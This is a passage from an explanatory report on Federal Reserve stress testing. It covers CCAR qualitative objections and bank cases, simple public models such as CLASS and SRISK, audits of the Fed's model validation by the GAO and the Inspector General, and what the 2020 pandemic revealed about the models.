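| Internal controls | Validated models, reliable data and independent audits | Staff compiled losses largely by hand and made fundamental errors |
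| Capital policy | Capital targets, and steps to take if capital falls short | The policy had no well-supported limits and no such steps |
| Scenario design | A recession that would hurt this particular bank | A bank reused events from the 2008 crisis although its business had changed |
| Projection methods | Models that respond to the bank's risks | A loss model for a major portfolio used very little data |

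None of these failings alone was enough for an objection. The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015) describes three usual grounds: a critical deficiency in an important area, significant deficiencies in several areas, or too little progress on problems supervisors had already raised.

The review took about three months. One team of examiners worked on a single bank, while other teams compared the same practice across many banks. They rated the bank in each area, and a committee of senior staff checked that the ratings were well supported and consistent. The recommendation then went through more senior staff to the Board of Governors, which made the decision. The Fed judged banks against its own expectations, which were higher for the largest banks, and did not set out to fail the worst few.

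After an objection, a bank could pay shareholders only what the Fed allowed in writing. The Fed usually allowed payouts up to the previous year's level, though it could stop them altogether. A bank with a conditional approval could make its planned payouts, but had to fix its weaknesses and submit a new plan within months. If the new plan was also poor, the Fed could restrict payouts.

### The record from 2012 to 2018

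In 2012, three of the 19 banks fell below the 5 percent benchmark in the Fed's projections and a fourth fell below another minimum, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2012* (2012). The Fed notified each bank individually of its decision. Its yearly results give these decisions for 2013 to 2018:

| Year | Banks | Objection on the numbers | Qualitative objection | Conditional approval |
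|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 18 | Ally | Ally, BB&T | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase |
| 2014 | 30 | Zions | Citigroup, HSBC, RBS Citizens, Santander | None |
| 2015 | 31 | None | Deutsche Bank, Santander | Bank of America |
| 2016 | 33 | None | Deutsche Bank, Santander | Morgan Stanley |
| 2017 | 34 | None | None | Capital One |
| 2018 | 35 | None | Deutsche Bank | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, State Street |

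The Fed rejected 12 plans in these six years, only two of them, Ally's and Zions's, because of their numbers. That count makes the numerical test look easier than it was, because from 2013 the Fed showed each bank its preliminary projections and let it reduce its planned payouts before the decision. In 2015, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley all fell below a minimum under their original plans and passed after reducing their planned payouts. A bank with poor data systems couldn't fix them by changing its payouts.

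Eight of the eleven qualitative objections went to US units of foreign banks. Many of these units were new to CCAR, and the Fed acknowledged that newcomers might struggle to meet its expectations.

The conditional approvals of 2018 were unusual because all three banks had fallen below at least one minimum. State Street's CET1 ratio dropped to 4.0 percent, against a requirement of 4.5 percent. The Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results* (2018) explains that a new tax law had caused a one-time fall in the banks' capital but would raise their later earnings. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to limit their payouts to roughly recent levels, and State Street had to improve its analysis of exposures to trading partners. The Fed had a reasonable case for treating the tax change as a special event, but a bank could not have predicted the decision from the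 published minimums alone.

### Citigroup in 2014

Citigroup wanted to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its dividend from 4 cents a year to 20 cents, according to Trefis' *Why The Fed Rejected Citigroup's Capital Plan* (2014). The Fed's objection blocked both increases but let the bank continue its existing payouts.

The Fed objected to Citigroup's capital plan because the bank could not adequately project revenue and losses for important parts of its global business, and because the scenarios it had designed for itself did not cover all its activities and exposures. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and the bank had not improved enough. The Fed said that no single deficiency would have justified an objection, but that together they made the bank's planning unreliable.

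Trefis notes that the main source of the trouble was, ironically, one of Citigroup's strengths, its spread across many countries. This makes the bank less exposed to a recession in any one country, but it also means the bank has to model many more economies and kinds of borrower. The Fed's own scenario covers the US economy in far more detail than others, so the Fed had good reason to want Citigroup to model those other economies well.

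The published explanation did not identify the countries or businesses that Citigroup had modelled badly. Shareholders lost a large payout and could not judge whether the decision was right. The bank passed a year later, with a projected ratio of 7.1 percent.

### Santander and Deutsche Bank

Santander's US unit failed CCAR the first three years it took part, although it never came close to failing on the numbers. Its lowest projected ratio was 7.9 percent in 2014, 9.4 percent in 2015 and 11.9 percent in 2016. In the 2016 scenario, its CET1 ratio fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

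In 2014 the Fed found deficiencies in the governance, internal controls, risk management and information systems of Santander's US unit, and in the analysis behind its capital plan. It found almost the same problems in 2015. The Fed's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016) reported that the unit had improved its projections of losses and revenue but still had problems with risk measurement, stress testing, controls and oversight.

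In 2015, the Fed projected that the lowest ratio of Deutsche Bank's US unit, Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, would be 34.7 percent, higher than any other bank's that year. It still rejected the unit's plan because of numerous weaknesses in how the unit identified risks, added them up, and projected losses and revenue. The Fed held the unit to the standards for the largest US banks because Deutsche Bank's American operations were large and complex.

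Deutsche Bank (2015) replied that its plan had not included any dividends or buybacks, so the objection had no immediate effect on payouts. The main penalty was presumably the publicity. The bank also said it had hired 1,300 people to improve its systems and controls, and more than 500 for control functions in the US, as part of a €1 billion investment it had already announced.

The Fed rejected the unit's plan again in 2016, though its projected ratio was 30.1 percent. The Fed saw some improvement but still found problems with risk measurement, stress testing and data. In 2018 it rejected the plan of another Deutsche Bank holding company, DB USA Corporation, whose projected ratio was 12.2 percent. It again found weak data, poor projections for many of the company's main businesses, and failings in risk management and internal audit.

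### Was the process fair?

The banks had some grounds for calling these objections subjective and unpredictable. The Fed conditionally approved Goldman Sachs's and JPMorgan Chase's plans in 2013 but declined to say what its concerns were, according to Fortune's *Fed approves capital plans from 16 of 18 big banks* (2013). It later published reasons for each bank, but they were so general that a reader comparing those for Santander's first two failures could hardly tell whether the bank had fixed anything.

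In *Additional Actions Could Help Ensure the Achievement of Stress Test Goals* (2016), Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that incomplete disclosure could weaken public confidence and make it harder to hold the Fed accountable, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives. The GAO also found that the Fed had not regularly updated its guidance on what it expected from banks and on peer banks' practices, even though banks had to meet those expectations every year.

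GAO wanted the Fed to disclose more about how it made qualitative assessments but did not call for an end to them. The industry had hoped for much harsher criticism, according to American Banker's *GAO All But Endorses Fed Stress Tests, Dashing Industry Hopes*.

The Fed did describe its standards in advance, in a long account of its expectations published in August 2013 and in more detailed guidance, adapted to banks of different sizes, in December 2015. But banks had no clear way to tell which weaknesses would bring a private letter and which would block their dividends. A checklist would have been more predictable, but a bank can complete one without understanding its risks.

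The best argument for the review is that examiners found problems that might not show up in the ratios. In 2018 they noticed that several banks had bought large trading positions to offset losses in the Fed's market shock. These positions improved the banks' test results, but the examiners questioned whether anyone would sell the banks such protection in a real crisis. Barr says that some such hedges, which paid off in a deep recession, cut projected losses by billions of dollars at some banks. Keeping them in place would have become prohibitively expensive as a real recession began.

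### Did banks get better at planning?

Most of the evidence of improvement comes from the Fed's own reviews. In 2016 it found that most of the large but simpler banks met or nearly met its expectations, while many of the largest and most complex still fell short. By 2018 it judged that most of the banks it reviewed met or nearly met its expectations, and that their methods generally produced credible estimates of losses and revenue.

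The share of banks receiving a qualitative objection also fell, from 4 of the 30 reviewed in 2014 to 2 of 33 in 2016 and 1 of 18 in 2018. These numbers are small, and the group of banks reviewed changed. The 2018 review was narrower than earlier ones, so the Fed was less likely to find problems. Even so, it found that controls at many banks were still below expectations, often because the banks had spent too little on data and information systems.

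The agency that ran the programme made this before-and-after comparison, without a group of similar banks that weren't reviewed. Other supervision and the banks' own experience of the crisis could also have produced the improvement. The threat to payouts probably helped, since boards notice a blocked dividend. But Deutsche Bank's repeated failures show that hiring many people doesn't quickly fix a bank's systems.

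### Why the Fed gave up the objection

The Fed first gave up qualitative objections for smaller and simpler banks. A rule of early 2017 limited these objections to banks with at least $250 billion in total assets, $75 billion in nonbank assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, according to Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve Releases 2017 CCAR Results* (2017), a law firm's summary. Thirteen banks remained subject to them. Examiners still reviewed planning at the other banks, but could no longer use those reviews to reject their plans.

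In March 2019 the Fed ended qualitative objections for most banks still subject to them, citing their improved planning. Banks newer to CCAR stayed subject to them until they passed their fourth yearly review. The Fed made no objections in the 2019 review, though the Federal Reserve (2019) gave Credit Suisse's US unit conditional approval and told it to fix weaknesses by October. The 2020 reform ended qualitative objections for the remaining banks, and the review of planning became an ordinary supervisory exam.

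Dividends and buybacks became more predictable for banks, because the Fed's judgment of their planning could no longer disrupt a year's payouts. Examiners can still find the same weaknesses and tell a bank to fix them, but their exams are confidential, so investors no longer learn which banks failed them. GAO had asked the Fed to explain its judgments more fully, but the public now sees less of them.

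Barr now thinks the 2020 reform may have made the stress tests less valuable. He says it promoted consistency but narrowed the range of facts the Board could consider when judging whether an individual bank had enough capital. For example, a bank whose ratio fell by 0.1 points in the test, as Santander's did in 2016, would now get the minimum buffer unless it planned very large dividends, even if its risk management were as poor as the Fed found Santander's to be.

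## How close can a simple public model come to the Fed's results?

The Fed's test uses 21 component models and confidential data on millions of loans. Some economists have tried to get similar results from banks' public accounts and a few regressions. A small model like this lets investors and researchers assess the banks themselves, and a large difference from the Fed's results gives them something specific to ask about. The Fed's policy is to choose the least complex of several equally sound approaches, so if a few regressions did as well as 21 models, it would have trouble justifying the cost of the larger system.

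Official stress tests need outside checks. *Assessing Financial Stability* (Hirtle, Kovner and colleagues, 2014) reports that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant US mortgage companies, regularly stress-tested both before 2008 but failed to foresee their insolvency that year.

### The CLASS model

That paper describes CLASS (Capital and Loss Assessment under Stress Scenarios), a small model from the New York Fed. The model takes a couple of minutes to run and projects income and capital for the 200 largest US banking firms, plus one artificial bank representing all the others.

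The data are the quarterly balance sheets and income statements that banks file publicly, from 1991 to September 2013. They give the total for each type of loan and how much of it the bank wrote off, but nothing about single borrowers. CLASS has 22 regressions: six for revenue and expenses, 15 for losses on different types of loan and one for gains and losses on securities. Most have the same form:

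ratio(t) = α + β₁ × ratio(t−1) + β₂ × macro(t) + ε(t)

The ratio, which might be losses divided by loans, depends on its value in the previous quarter and on one or more scenario variables. The error term, ε, is whatever these don't explain. Most of the revenue and expense equations also include the bank's mix of assets, because a credit card lender earns much higher interest than a mortgage lender.

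For credit cards, the estimated equation is:

NCO(t) = 0.721 + 0.856 × NCO(t−1) + 0.359 × ΔU(t)

NCO is the net charge-off rate, the share of balances that banks write off in a year, minus what they recover. ΔU is the quarterly change in the unemployment rate, multiplied by four to annualize it. In the third quarter of 2013 the charge-off rate was 3.3 percent. If unemployment had then risen by one point a quarter for a year, the equation would give rates of 5.0, 6.4, 7.6 and 8.7 percent. If unemployment then held steady, the rate would drift back towards 5.0 percent, which is 0.721 divided by (1 − 0.856).

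The equation responds to a rise in unemployment but not to its level, so projected card losses would return to normal even if the rate stayed at 11 percent for years. It also uses the same coefficients for every bank. A lender to people with poor credit starts from a higher loss rate, but a given rise in unemployment raises that rate by the same number of percentage points as it does for a lender to the rich.

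The mortgage equations use house prices instead, and falls have a larger effect than rises. A 20 percent fall over a year adds about 0.4 points to the annual charge-off rate on first mortgages in each quarter, while a 20 percent rise lowers it by only 0.03 points.

To get from these ratios to capital, CLASS multiplies them by the bank's balances, which grow by 1.25 percent a quarter in every scenario. Loan loss reserves must cover at least the next four quarters of projected charge-offs. Dividends follow a simple rule:

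D(t) = max(0.9 × D(t−1) + 0.1 × D*(t), 0)

where D* is 45 percent of after-tax income. A bank that starts losing money therefore cuts its dividend only gradually.

Assumptions about asset growth can matter more than the regressions. In a simulated repeat of the 2007–09 crisis, the industry's ratio of tier 1 common capital fell from 11.9 to 10.1 percent over nine quarters. The ratio ended near 9 percent when assets grew by 2.5 percent a quarter, and near 13 percent, above its starting level, when they shrank by 1.25 percent a quarter.

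### CLASS against the Fed and against the crisis

Hirtle and colleagues ran CLASS on the Fed's severely adverse scenario for 2014 and compared its projections with the Fed's for the 30 banks in that year's test. R² measures how closely the two sets of projections are related across banks, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| | CLASS | Fed | R² across banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue after trading losses, % of assets | 1.97 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
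| Provisions for loan losses, % of assets | 1.99 | 2.88 | 0.66 |
| Pre-tax income, % of assets | −0.05 | −1.57 | 0.34 |
| Change in capital ratio, points | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0.09 |

The agreement weakens with each step towards capital, the figure that matters for a bank's requirement. CLASS projected only half the fall in capital that the Fed did, and it was little better than chance at predicting which banks would lose the most capital. Part of the reason is that CLASS has no global market shock, leaves out unrealised losses on securities, and makes different assumptions about dividends and growth. The paper recommends CLASS for following the whole industry over time and advises caution in applying it to a single bank.

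The paper also compares CLASS's projections with real losses, starting from banks' accounts in mid-2007 and feeding in what then happened to the economy. The model projected charge-offs of 1.93 percent of loans a year, and the actual rate was 1.99 percent. It projected that the capital ratio would fall by 1.1 percentage points by the end of 2008, but the ratio fell by 1.8.

CLASS does much worse for individual banks. The R² for charge-off rates was 0.67 when larger banks were given more weight, but 0.12 when all banks were weighted equally. The paper attributes this to the fact that CLASS distinguishes between types of assets, such as construction loans and Treasury bonds, but not between good and bad construction loans, a limitation that matters most for smaller, specialised banks. This is probably the best argument for the Fed's loan-level data, though it isn't proof, because the comparison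 doesn't include a detailed model run on the same banks from the same starting point.

Even this record somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The comparison covers 164 of the 200 largest firms and leaves out those that had disappeared by the end of 2008, some of which had presumably failed. The coefficients also come from data that include the crisis, although a version using only data up to mid-2007 ranked banks' returns about as well.

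CLASS looks better as an early warning. For each quarter since 2002, it estimates how much more capital banks would have needed to keep their capital ratios above 8 percent in a repeat of the crisis. This shortfall rose by 83 percent between early 2004 and early 2007, from $113 billion to $206 billion, while the industry's assets grew by 33 percent. Over most of that period, the price of insuring large banks' debt against default was falling. The shortfall still roughly doubled when calculated with only the data available at the time. But both calculations assume the 2007–09 recession, including its fall in house prices, and few people in 2004 would have chosen such a scenario.

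The mortgage equations show how two models can agree and both be wrong. House prices had mostly risen before the crisis and mortgage losses had been low, so equations estimated without the crisis years showed little effect of house prices on losses. A far more detailed model estimated on the same years would probably have missed that effect too, so agreement between the two would not have been a good reason to trust either.

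### Does the economy predict how banks will do?

All of these models assume that variables such as unemployment help to predict a bank's results. Guerrieri and Welch (2012) tested this in *Can Macro Variables Used in Stress Testing Forecast the Performance of Banks?*, using the combined results of the 25 largest US bank holding companies from 1985 to 2011. They ran a small regression for each economic variable, averaged the forecasts and compared them with a "random walk", which assumes that next year's figure will equal today's.

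A combination of unemployment, GDP and house prices predicted loan losses better than the random walk at every horizon. The gains for interest margins and capital ratios were modest, and no combination beat the random walk at every horizon for pre-provision net revenue. With a sample that ended just before the crisis, even the best model of loan losses failed to beat the random walk at every horizon.

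They then applied their best models to the Fed's 2012 scenarios. For most of the nine quarters, the projection for the severe recession fell inside the margin of error around the projection for normal conditions. The predicted capital ratio also rose in the severe recession, because it had risen in the three recessions in the data. Banks presumably raised capital or cut lending then. The Fed's test deliberately assumes that banks don't shrink, so past capital ratios are a poor guide to how banks would fare under it.

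These are industry totals, and loan-level data may well show stronger links. Kupiec (2020) is more pessimistic and finds at best a weak correlation between US banks' performance and the usual scenario variables.

Kupiec's earlier paper, *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* (2018), used the financial crisis to compare several kinds of model, including imitations of CLASS. A single equation estimated with Lasso, a method that penalises large coefficients and drops most of the variables, was by far the most accurate. Nobody could have predicted this from how well each model fitted the earlier data. This complicates the Fed's preference for the simplest of several equally sound models, because models that look equally sound can perform very differently in a crisis. However, the ranking rests on one crisis, and a different model might do best in the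 next.

Small differences in design can also change the answer completely. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large banks, describes a later comparison by Kupiec of six fairly ordinary models on 14 banks. Depending on the model, between zero and six banks ran short of capital, and the total shortfall ranged from nothing to more than $900 billion. The group wants the Fed to disclose more about its models but concedes that this range doesn't apply directly to the Fed's, which use much more detailed data. In Kupiec (2019), *Policy uncertainty, financial stability, and stress testing*, forecasts from a model of one representative bank differed greatly from those of models fitted to each bank separately, and from what actually happened. This adds to the evidence that industry-wide relationships can give inaccurate forecasts for individual banks.

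### Last year's result as a forecast

Anyone who only wants to predict the Fed's figures can start with the previous year's. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared projected losses for the 18 banks that took the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. Across banks and types of loan, the correlation between the dollar losses projected in the 2013 and 2014 tests was 0.99.

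Most of that is just size. In 2014 the projected loan losses ranged from $0.5 billion at one bank to $55.5 billion at another, so a forecast that knew only how big each bank was would also have looked impressive. Loss rates are a fairer test:

| Correlation of banks' loss rates | 2012 and 2013 | 2013 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Commercial and industrial | 0.37 | 0.46 |
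| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Other consumer loans | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Other loans | 0.17 | 0.55 |

Every correlation rose, though some remained low. Adding banks' actual charge-offs or share prices to the forecast did not help much.

High correlations may only mean that the banks kept making the same kinds of loan, which ought to produce stable results. The trading losses look more suspicious because trading positions change quickly, yet for the six banks with trading losses in all three years, the 2013 losses explained 87 percent of the variation in the 2014 losses. Six banks is a very small sample, though, and bank size must account for some of the pattern here too.

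Stronger evidence comes from comparing two scenarios from the same year. In 2014 the Fed published results for an "adverse" scenario as well as the severely adverse one. Each consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt different banks in different ways. But within each bank, loss rates in one scenario were almost a fixed multiple of those in the other, with an average R² of 0.96. Bank of America's were a little over 25 percent higher in the harsher scenario for nearly every type of loan. The second scenario therefore added very little information about where the banks were vulnerable.

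Investors also seem to have learned little from the 2014 loss rates. Among 17 banks, the correlation between a bank's projected loss rate and its unexpected share price move the next day was 0.12, which is not statistically significant. With so few banks and a single day, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Glasserman and Tangirala worry that banks will adjust their business to suit a test they can predict. They suggest varying the type of scenario as well as its severity, which would take almost no extra work. They also suggest running many more scenarios and modelling how trouble at one bank spreads to others, both of which would take more.

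### A benchmark from share prices

CLASS and the Fed's models both rely on accounting figures and regulatory capital. Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, used share prices instead. Their measure, SRISK, is the capital a bank would need to raise in a market crisis:

SRISK = k × D − (1 − k) × (1 − LRMES) × MV

D is the bank's debt and MV is the market value of its shares. LRMES is the fraction of that value the shares would be expected to lose in the crisis, and k is the required ratio of equity to total assets, 8 percent for US banks.

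The small bank from the start of this report has $94 billion of debt. If its shares were worth $6 billion and lost half their value, it would have $3 billion of equity and $97 billion of debt and equity combined. It would need equity equal to 8 percent of that total, or $7.8 billion, so it would be $4.8 billion short. In the earlier calculation, the same bank came through a recession with a CET1 ratio of 7 percent, well above the 4.5 percent minimum. Much of the difference comes from risk weights, which count its $100 billion of assets as $60 billion.

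The real comparisons gave similar results. The two methods largely agreed on which banks would lose most. The rank correlation with the Fed's projected losses was 0.68 in 2009, 0.85 in 2012 and 0.84 in 2013, though bank size raises these correlations too. The methods differed greatly on capital shortfalls. For 18 of the banks in the 2009 test, the official shortfall was $63 billion, spread over nine banks, while SRISK was $674 billion, spread over all 18.

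In the European stress test of July 2011, the official capital shortfall was €1.2 billion, while SRISK was €886 billion. The test showed that Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, had €7.9 billion more capital than it needed, but by SRISK it was €26 billion short. Governments bailed it out that October.

Acharya and colleagues blame the risk weights. When they replaced risk-weighted assets with total assets in the European test, the shortfall rose to €390 billion and the ranking of banks moved much closer to SRISK's. Some of this was bound to happen because SRISK ignores risk weights. Better evidence is that the test's risk weights alone explained only about 3 percent of the differences in how volatile banks' shares later became.

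There is also some reason to doubt SRISK's dollar figures. The US banks recovered after 2009 while raising far less than $674 billion, though government guarantees helped. Share prices can also be too high. Hirtle and colleagues found that SRISK rose later than the CLASS shortfall before the crisis, probably because bank share prices were still high in 2006. A market benchmark is useful because its errors differ from those of a model built on accounts, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two accounting models.

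### Rebuilding the models from outside

CLASS is still in use in modified form. The Minneapolis Fed's *Frequently asked questions about the Minneapolis stress test model* describes a stress test tool built on a 2016 version of CLASS, with some changes that make the results easier to replicate.

The Fed's October 2025 documentation allows a more direct check than any of these benchmarks. A researcher can run hypothetical loans through the published equations and see how the projected loss changes with the borrower's credit score or the value of the collateral, which comparing totals for whole banks can't show. An outsider still can't reproduce a bank's result without its FR Y-14 data, and the June 2026 results came mostly from the previous year's models.

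## Who checks the Fed's own models?

Because only Fed staff can run the Fed's models on the banks' confidential data, a lot depends on how well the Fed checks its own work.

In a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, the Fed told banks how to check their own models. It told them to have each model challenged by competent people who hadn't built it and who had enough influence to get it changed. It also told them to document their models, list them in an inventory, and manage the risk from each model and from all of them together.

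In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the revised guidance mentioned earlier, which lets a bank fit its checks to its size and its use of models. It is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. It does not apply to generative or agentic AI models, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Patomak.

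The Fed wrote the SR 11-7 standard for banks, but the head of its supervision division expected the Fed's own models to meet it too, according to *The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing Model* (2015), a report by the Fed's Inspector General. Auditors have therefore judged the Fed by the same standard.

### Who does what

Economists and analysts from the Board and the regional Reserve Banks build the models. In 2016 they worked in 11 teams, one of which handled 22 models of revenue and expenses. A committee of senior staff, the Model Oversight Group, supervises their work. Sean Campbell (2024), a former member who now works for the Financial Services Forum, told Congress that the group approved the results and any model changes at the staff level.

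A separate unit validates the models. Some of its reviewers ask whether a model makes sense and performs well, while others check the controls on it, such as how staff approve and test changes. They rank the problems they find, and the developers are supposed to respond to the most serious ones before the Fed uses the model. A panel of outside academics, the Model Validation Council, advises the unit on the programme as a whole. In its Stress Testing Policy Statement of February 2019, the Fed committed to keeping validators and developers independent of each other.

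The separation was weaker at the top. In 2015 the Model Oversight Group and the validation unit both reported to the director of supervision, who was also in charge of the stress test. According to GAO, the director could let the Fed use a model that the validators had not approved. Someone has to make that decision, because the test has a deadline every year, but it meant the validators could not block a model they objected to.

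### The Inspector General's report of 2015

The Fed's validators had already found many of the problems themselves. In 2014 they compared their work with SR 11-7 and with practice at large banks, which generally had full-time validators working all year. The Fed borrowed about 85 people from other jobs and gave them eight weeks to review the models, then three more to check the developers' responses to the most serious findings.

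A second internal review that year found "fundamental weaknesses in key areas" of how the Fed governed its models. It added that when examiners found similar problems at a bank, they typically told the bank to fix them, sometimes immediately. At the time, the Fed was rejecting some banks' capital plans partly because the banks' controls were weak.

The Federal Reserve OIG added problems of its own:

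- Developers sometimes changed a model after the reviewers had gone back to their normal jobs. Some reviewers saw the changes only the next year, and some didn't know about them. The validators had themselves found a much higher risk of error in models with large late changes.
- One team skipped a model bought from a vendor because it was widely used and therefore trusted. SR 11-7 required the same scrutiny for vendors' models, and the team did not record its decision.
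- Nine of ten reviewers interviewed described some obstacle to their work, such as lack of time or poor documentation, but only three had mentioned any in their reports.
- For some models, very few people in the whole Federal Reserve System had the expertise to do the review.

The third finding may be the worst, because a manager reading a clean report would have thought the review was more thorough than it was. The Inspector General looked at only about 16 percent of the main models and emphasized the riskier ones, so we can't tell how common these failings were.

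The Fed had already decided to move validation to the Minneapolis Fed and give it a permanent staff. This dealt with the shortage of time but created a smaller problem, because the same person might review the same model every year and stop noticing its faults. The Fed promised to rotate reviewers.

### GAO and the system of models

GAO reported in 2016 that when the Fed began using its 2015 models, 24 of the validators' high-risk findings were either unaddressed or had led to changes that nobody had yet validated. Another 71 less serious findings had been open for at least a year. Some delays were reasonable, since a structural change can take more than one cycle or need data that the Fed doesn't have, but the Fed was using these models to help decide whether banks could pay dividends.

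GAO's main criticism was that the Fed checked each model separately but not the whole system. The Fed had not documented how the models fitted together. It also had not worked out how uncertain the final capital ratios were, although it acts on those ratios.

Fed staff replied that the system was largely additive. A bank's total losses are the sum of losses on different portfolios, they said, so testing one model already shows its effect on the total. GAO answered that some models affect both the numerator and the denominator of the capital ratio. The model that projected the size of banks' balance sheets also supplied inputs to almost all the others. In 2014 validators asked its developers to test how different assumptions would change the final ratios, but the developers had not done so by July 2016. The Fed has since removed much of this problem by holding balance sheets constant.

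Even if the models' results were simply added together, the Fed's reply would not be enough, because testing models one at a time can't show whether their errors are independent. Suppose ten models each have a typical error worth 0.2 percentage points of a bank's capital ratio. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the total is 0.2 × √10, or about 0.6 points. If all ten models share a wrong assumption, the errors can add up to 2 points. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is the difference between $6 billion and $20 billion of capital.

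Staff also told GAO that calculating margins of error for the final ratios would take a lot of work and might have no clear use. But the Fed sets buffers to a tenth of a percentage point, so the margins would clearly be useful.

The Board also had not said how much error it would accept, so each team decided for itself. One team called its model reasonable because predicted defaults were within 0.1 percentage points of actual defaults. But the predicted default rate was only about 0.8 percent, so the model was off by 12 percent. For the hypothetical bank in the earlier example, loan losses 12 percent higher than projected would lower the capital ratio by almost 0.4 percentage points.

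The Fed took more than seven years to finish carrying out GAO's recommendations on model risk. Mike Alix, a consultant at PwC, told American Banker that GAO's recommendations were "really tweaks", which may be fair for the report as a whole but less so for those on model risk.

### What the Fed fixed

| Recommendation | When the Fed acted |
|---|---|
| Inspector General: eight changes to staffing, late-change reviews, the model inventory and validation reports | Apparently all closed by September 2017 |
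| GAO: apply the modelling principles to the whole system | From 2017 |
| GAO: document how the models fit together | 2019 |
| GAO: test the uncertainty of the final capital ratios | Mostly by January 2021 |
| GAO: tell the Board about that uncertainty | Procedures finished in March 2024 |
| GAO: have the Board say how much uncertainty it accepts | Procedures finished in March 2024 |

The first row is an inference from the Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2017), which lists every report that still had open recommendations and does not include the 2015 report. A recommendation can also be closed because it no longer applies or because the overseers decide that no more action is needed.

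The evidence for the rows on GAO's recommendations is stronger, because GAO publishes its reason for closing each one. GAO counted eight stress test recommendations as open in 2019, including some on scenario design, and five in March 2020 (*Federal Reserve Recommendations*, 2020). The recommendation to tell the Board how uncertain the stress test results are was among the last the Fed completed. By then the Fed had been using those results to set capital buffers for over three years.

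GAO confirmed in 2024 that the procedures exist. The public still can't judge how well they work, because the Fed publishes a single lowest ratio for each bank, without a margin of error.

Later audits came close to the subject without repeating the 2015 review:

- The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) covered two other models that the Fed uses in supervision. It asked the Fed to record the status of each validation finding, a deadline for fixing it and the person responsible. So the Fed was still having trouble keeping track of known problems, at least outside the stress test.
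- Another report from the same month, by the Federal Reserve OIG (2022), looked at how the Board reviews and approves proposals, including the stress test scenarios and results of 2020 and 2021. It recommended improvements to the process, and the Board agreed.
- GAO's *Improvements Needed to Policies and Procedures for Regulatory Analysis* (2024) asked 12 banks about changes to the tests since 2017. Most of their comments were favourable, but some banks wanted more information about the tests.

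Validation now appears to affect the models. The Federal Reserve's *Model Changes for the 2024 Stress Test* (2024) lists validation findings among the reasons for changing a model, and the Federal Reserve (2024) had independent reviewers examine its adjustments for that year's test.

On this record, the Fed fell short of its own standard in 2014 and 2015. It has since fixed the failings that auditors identified, at least formally.

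### How do you check a forecast of something that doesn't happen?

Even a better-staffed review team would have few chances to test the Fed's projections against actual losses. The Fed projects what a bank would lose if unemployment reached 10 percent. If unemployment stays at 4 percent, the bank's actual losses don't show whether the projection was accurate. Since the Second World War the US unemployment rate has reached 10 percent in only three episodes, beginning in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and detailed data on individual loans barely cover the first.

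Validators therefore have to use substitutes. The most direct is a backtest, in which they give the model the actual path of the economy in a past recession and compare its projections with the losses that followed. This works best if they estimate the model without data from that recession, because otherwise the model has already been fitted to the losses it is being tested on. But leaving out 2007 to 2009 removes most of the evidence about severe losses, as the mortgage equations in CLASS showed.

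Having millions of loans helps less than one might expect, because all the mortgages of 2008 went through the same recession. They contain a lot of evidence about which borrowers default first, but much less about how defaults will respond to a different kind of recession. The Fed acknowledged in its 2025 documentation that the models also miss features peculiar to one bank, so they could do very well in a backtest of the industry's total losses even if their projections for individual banks were badly wrong.

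In a sensitivity test, validators change one input or assumption and see how far the result moves. For example, they can raise a bank's revenue for last year and check how much its projected revenue in the recession rises. A large effect would suggest that the model relies too heavily on a recent good year. The test can't show how large the effect should be, so someone still has to judge that.

Banks can apply a similar plausibility test. In 2025, Morgan Stanley challenged the jump in credit spreads implied by the losses the Fed projected on some of the bank's loans. Yearly public comment on the models should bring in more people who can make such arguments.

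The third substitute is a benchmark, such as a simple public model, the bank's own projection or a measure based on share prices. Benchmarks are more useful for finding errors than for showing that there are none.

The best of these checks is probably a backtest on a recession that the developers had never seen, and 2020 seemed to provide one.

### What 2020 showed

In the scenario the Fed published in February 2020, unemployment peaked at 10 percent. In April, with much of the economy closed by the pandemic, the actual rate was 14.8 percent. The Fed added several harsher scenarios for the pandemic and published the overall results in June. In those scenarios, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.0 percent to between 7.7 and 9.5 percent.

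The actual ratio rose to about 13 percent by the end of the year. Banks set aside large reserves in the spring, but most of the expected defaults never happened.

The models greatly overstated the losses if judged by unemployment alone, but Congress had sent money to households, raised unemployment benefits and supported small businesses, and lenders had let many borrowers postpone payments. The June scenarios left out the stimulus payments and extra unemployment benefits. House prices also rose that year, while the February scenario had them falling steeply. The Fed's limits on dividends and buybacks also kept more capital in the banks.

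The experience of 2020 showed that unemployment in these models is partly a proxy for lost income, and that it can be a poor proxy when the government replaces that income. This matters because the models' coefficients come mostly from recessions with much less government help. A fair backtest would use actual incomes and house prices as well as unemployment, but even then a model might have no way to represent postponed payments.

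The banks' experience in 2020 also doesn't prove that they had enough capital, because we don't know what they would have lost without the support.

### One model for every bank

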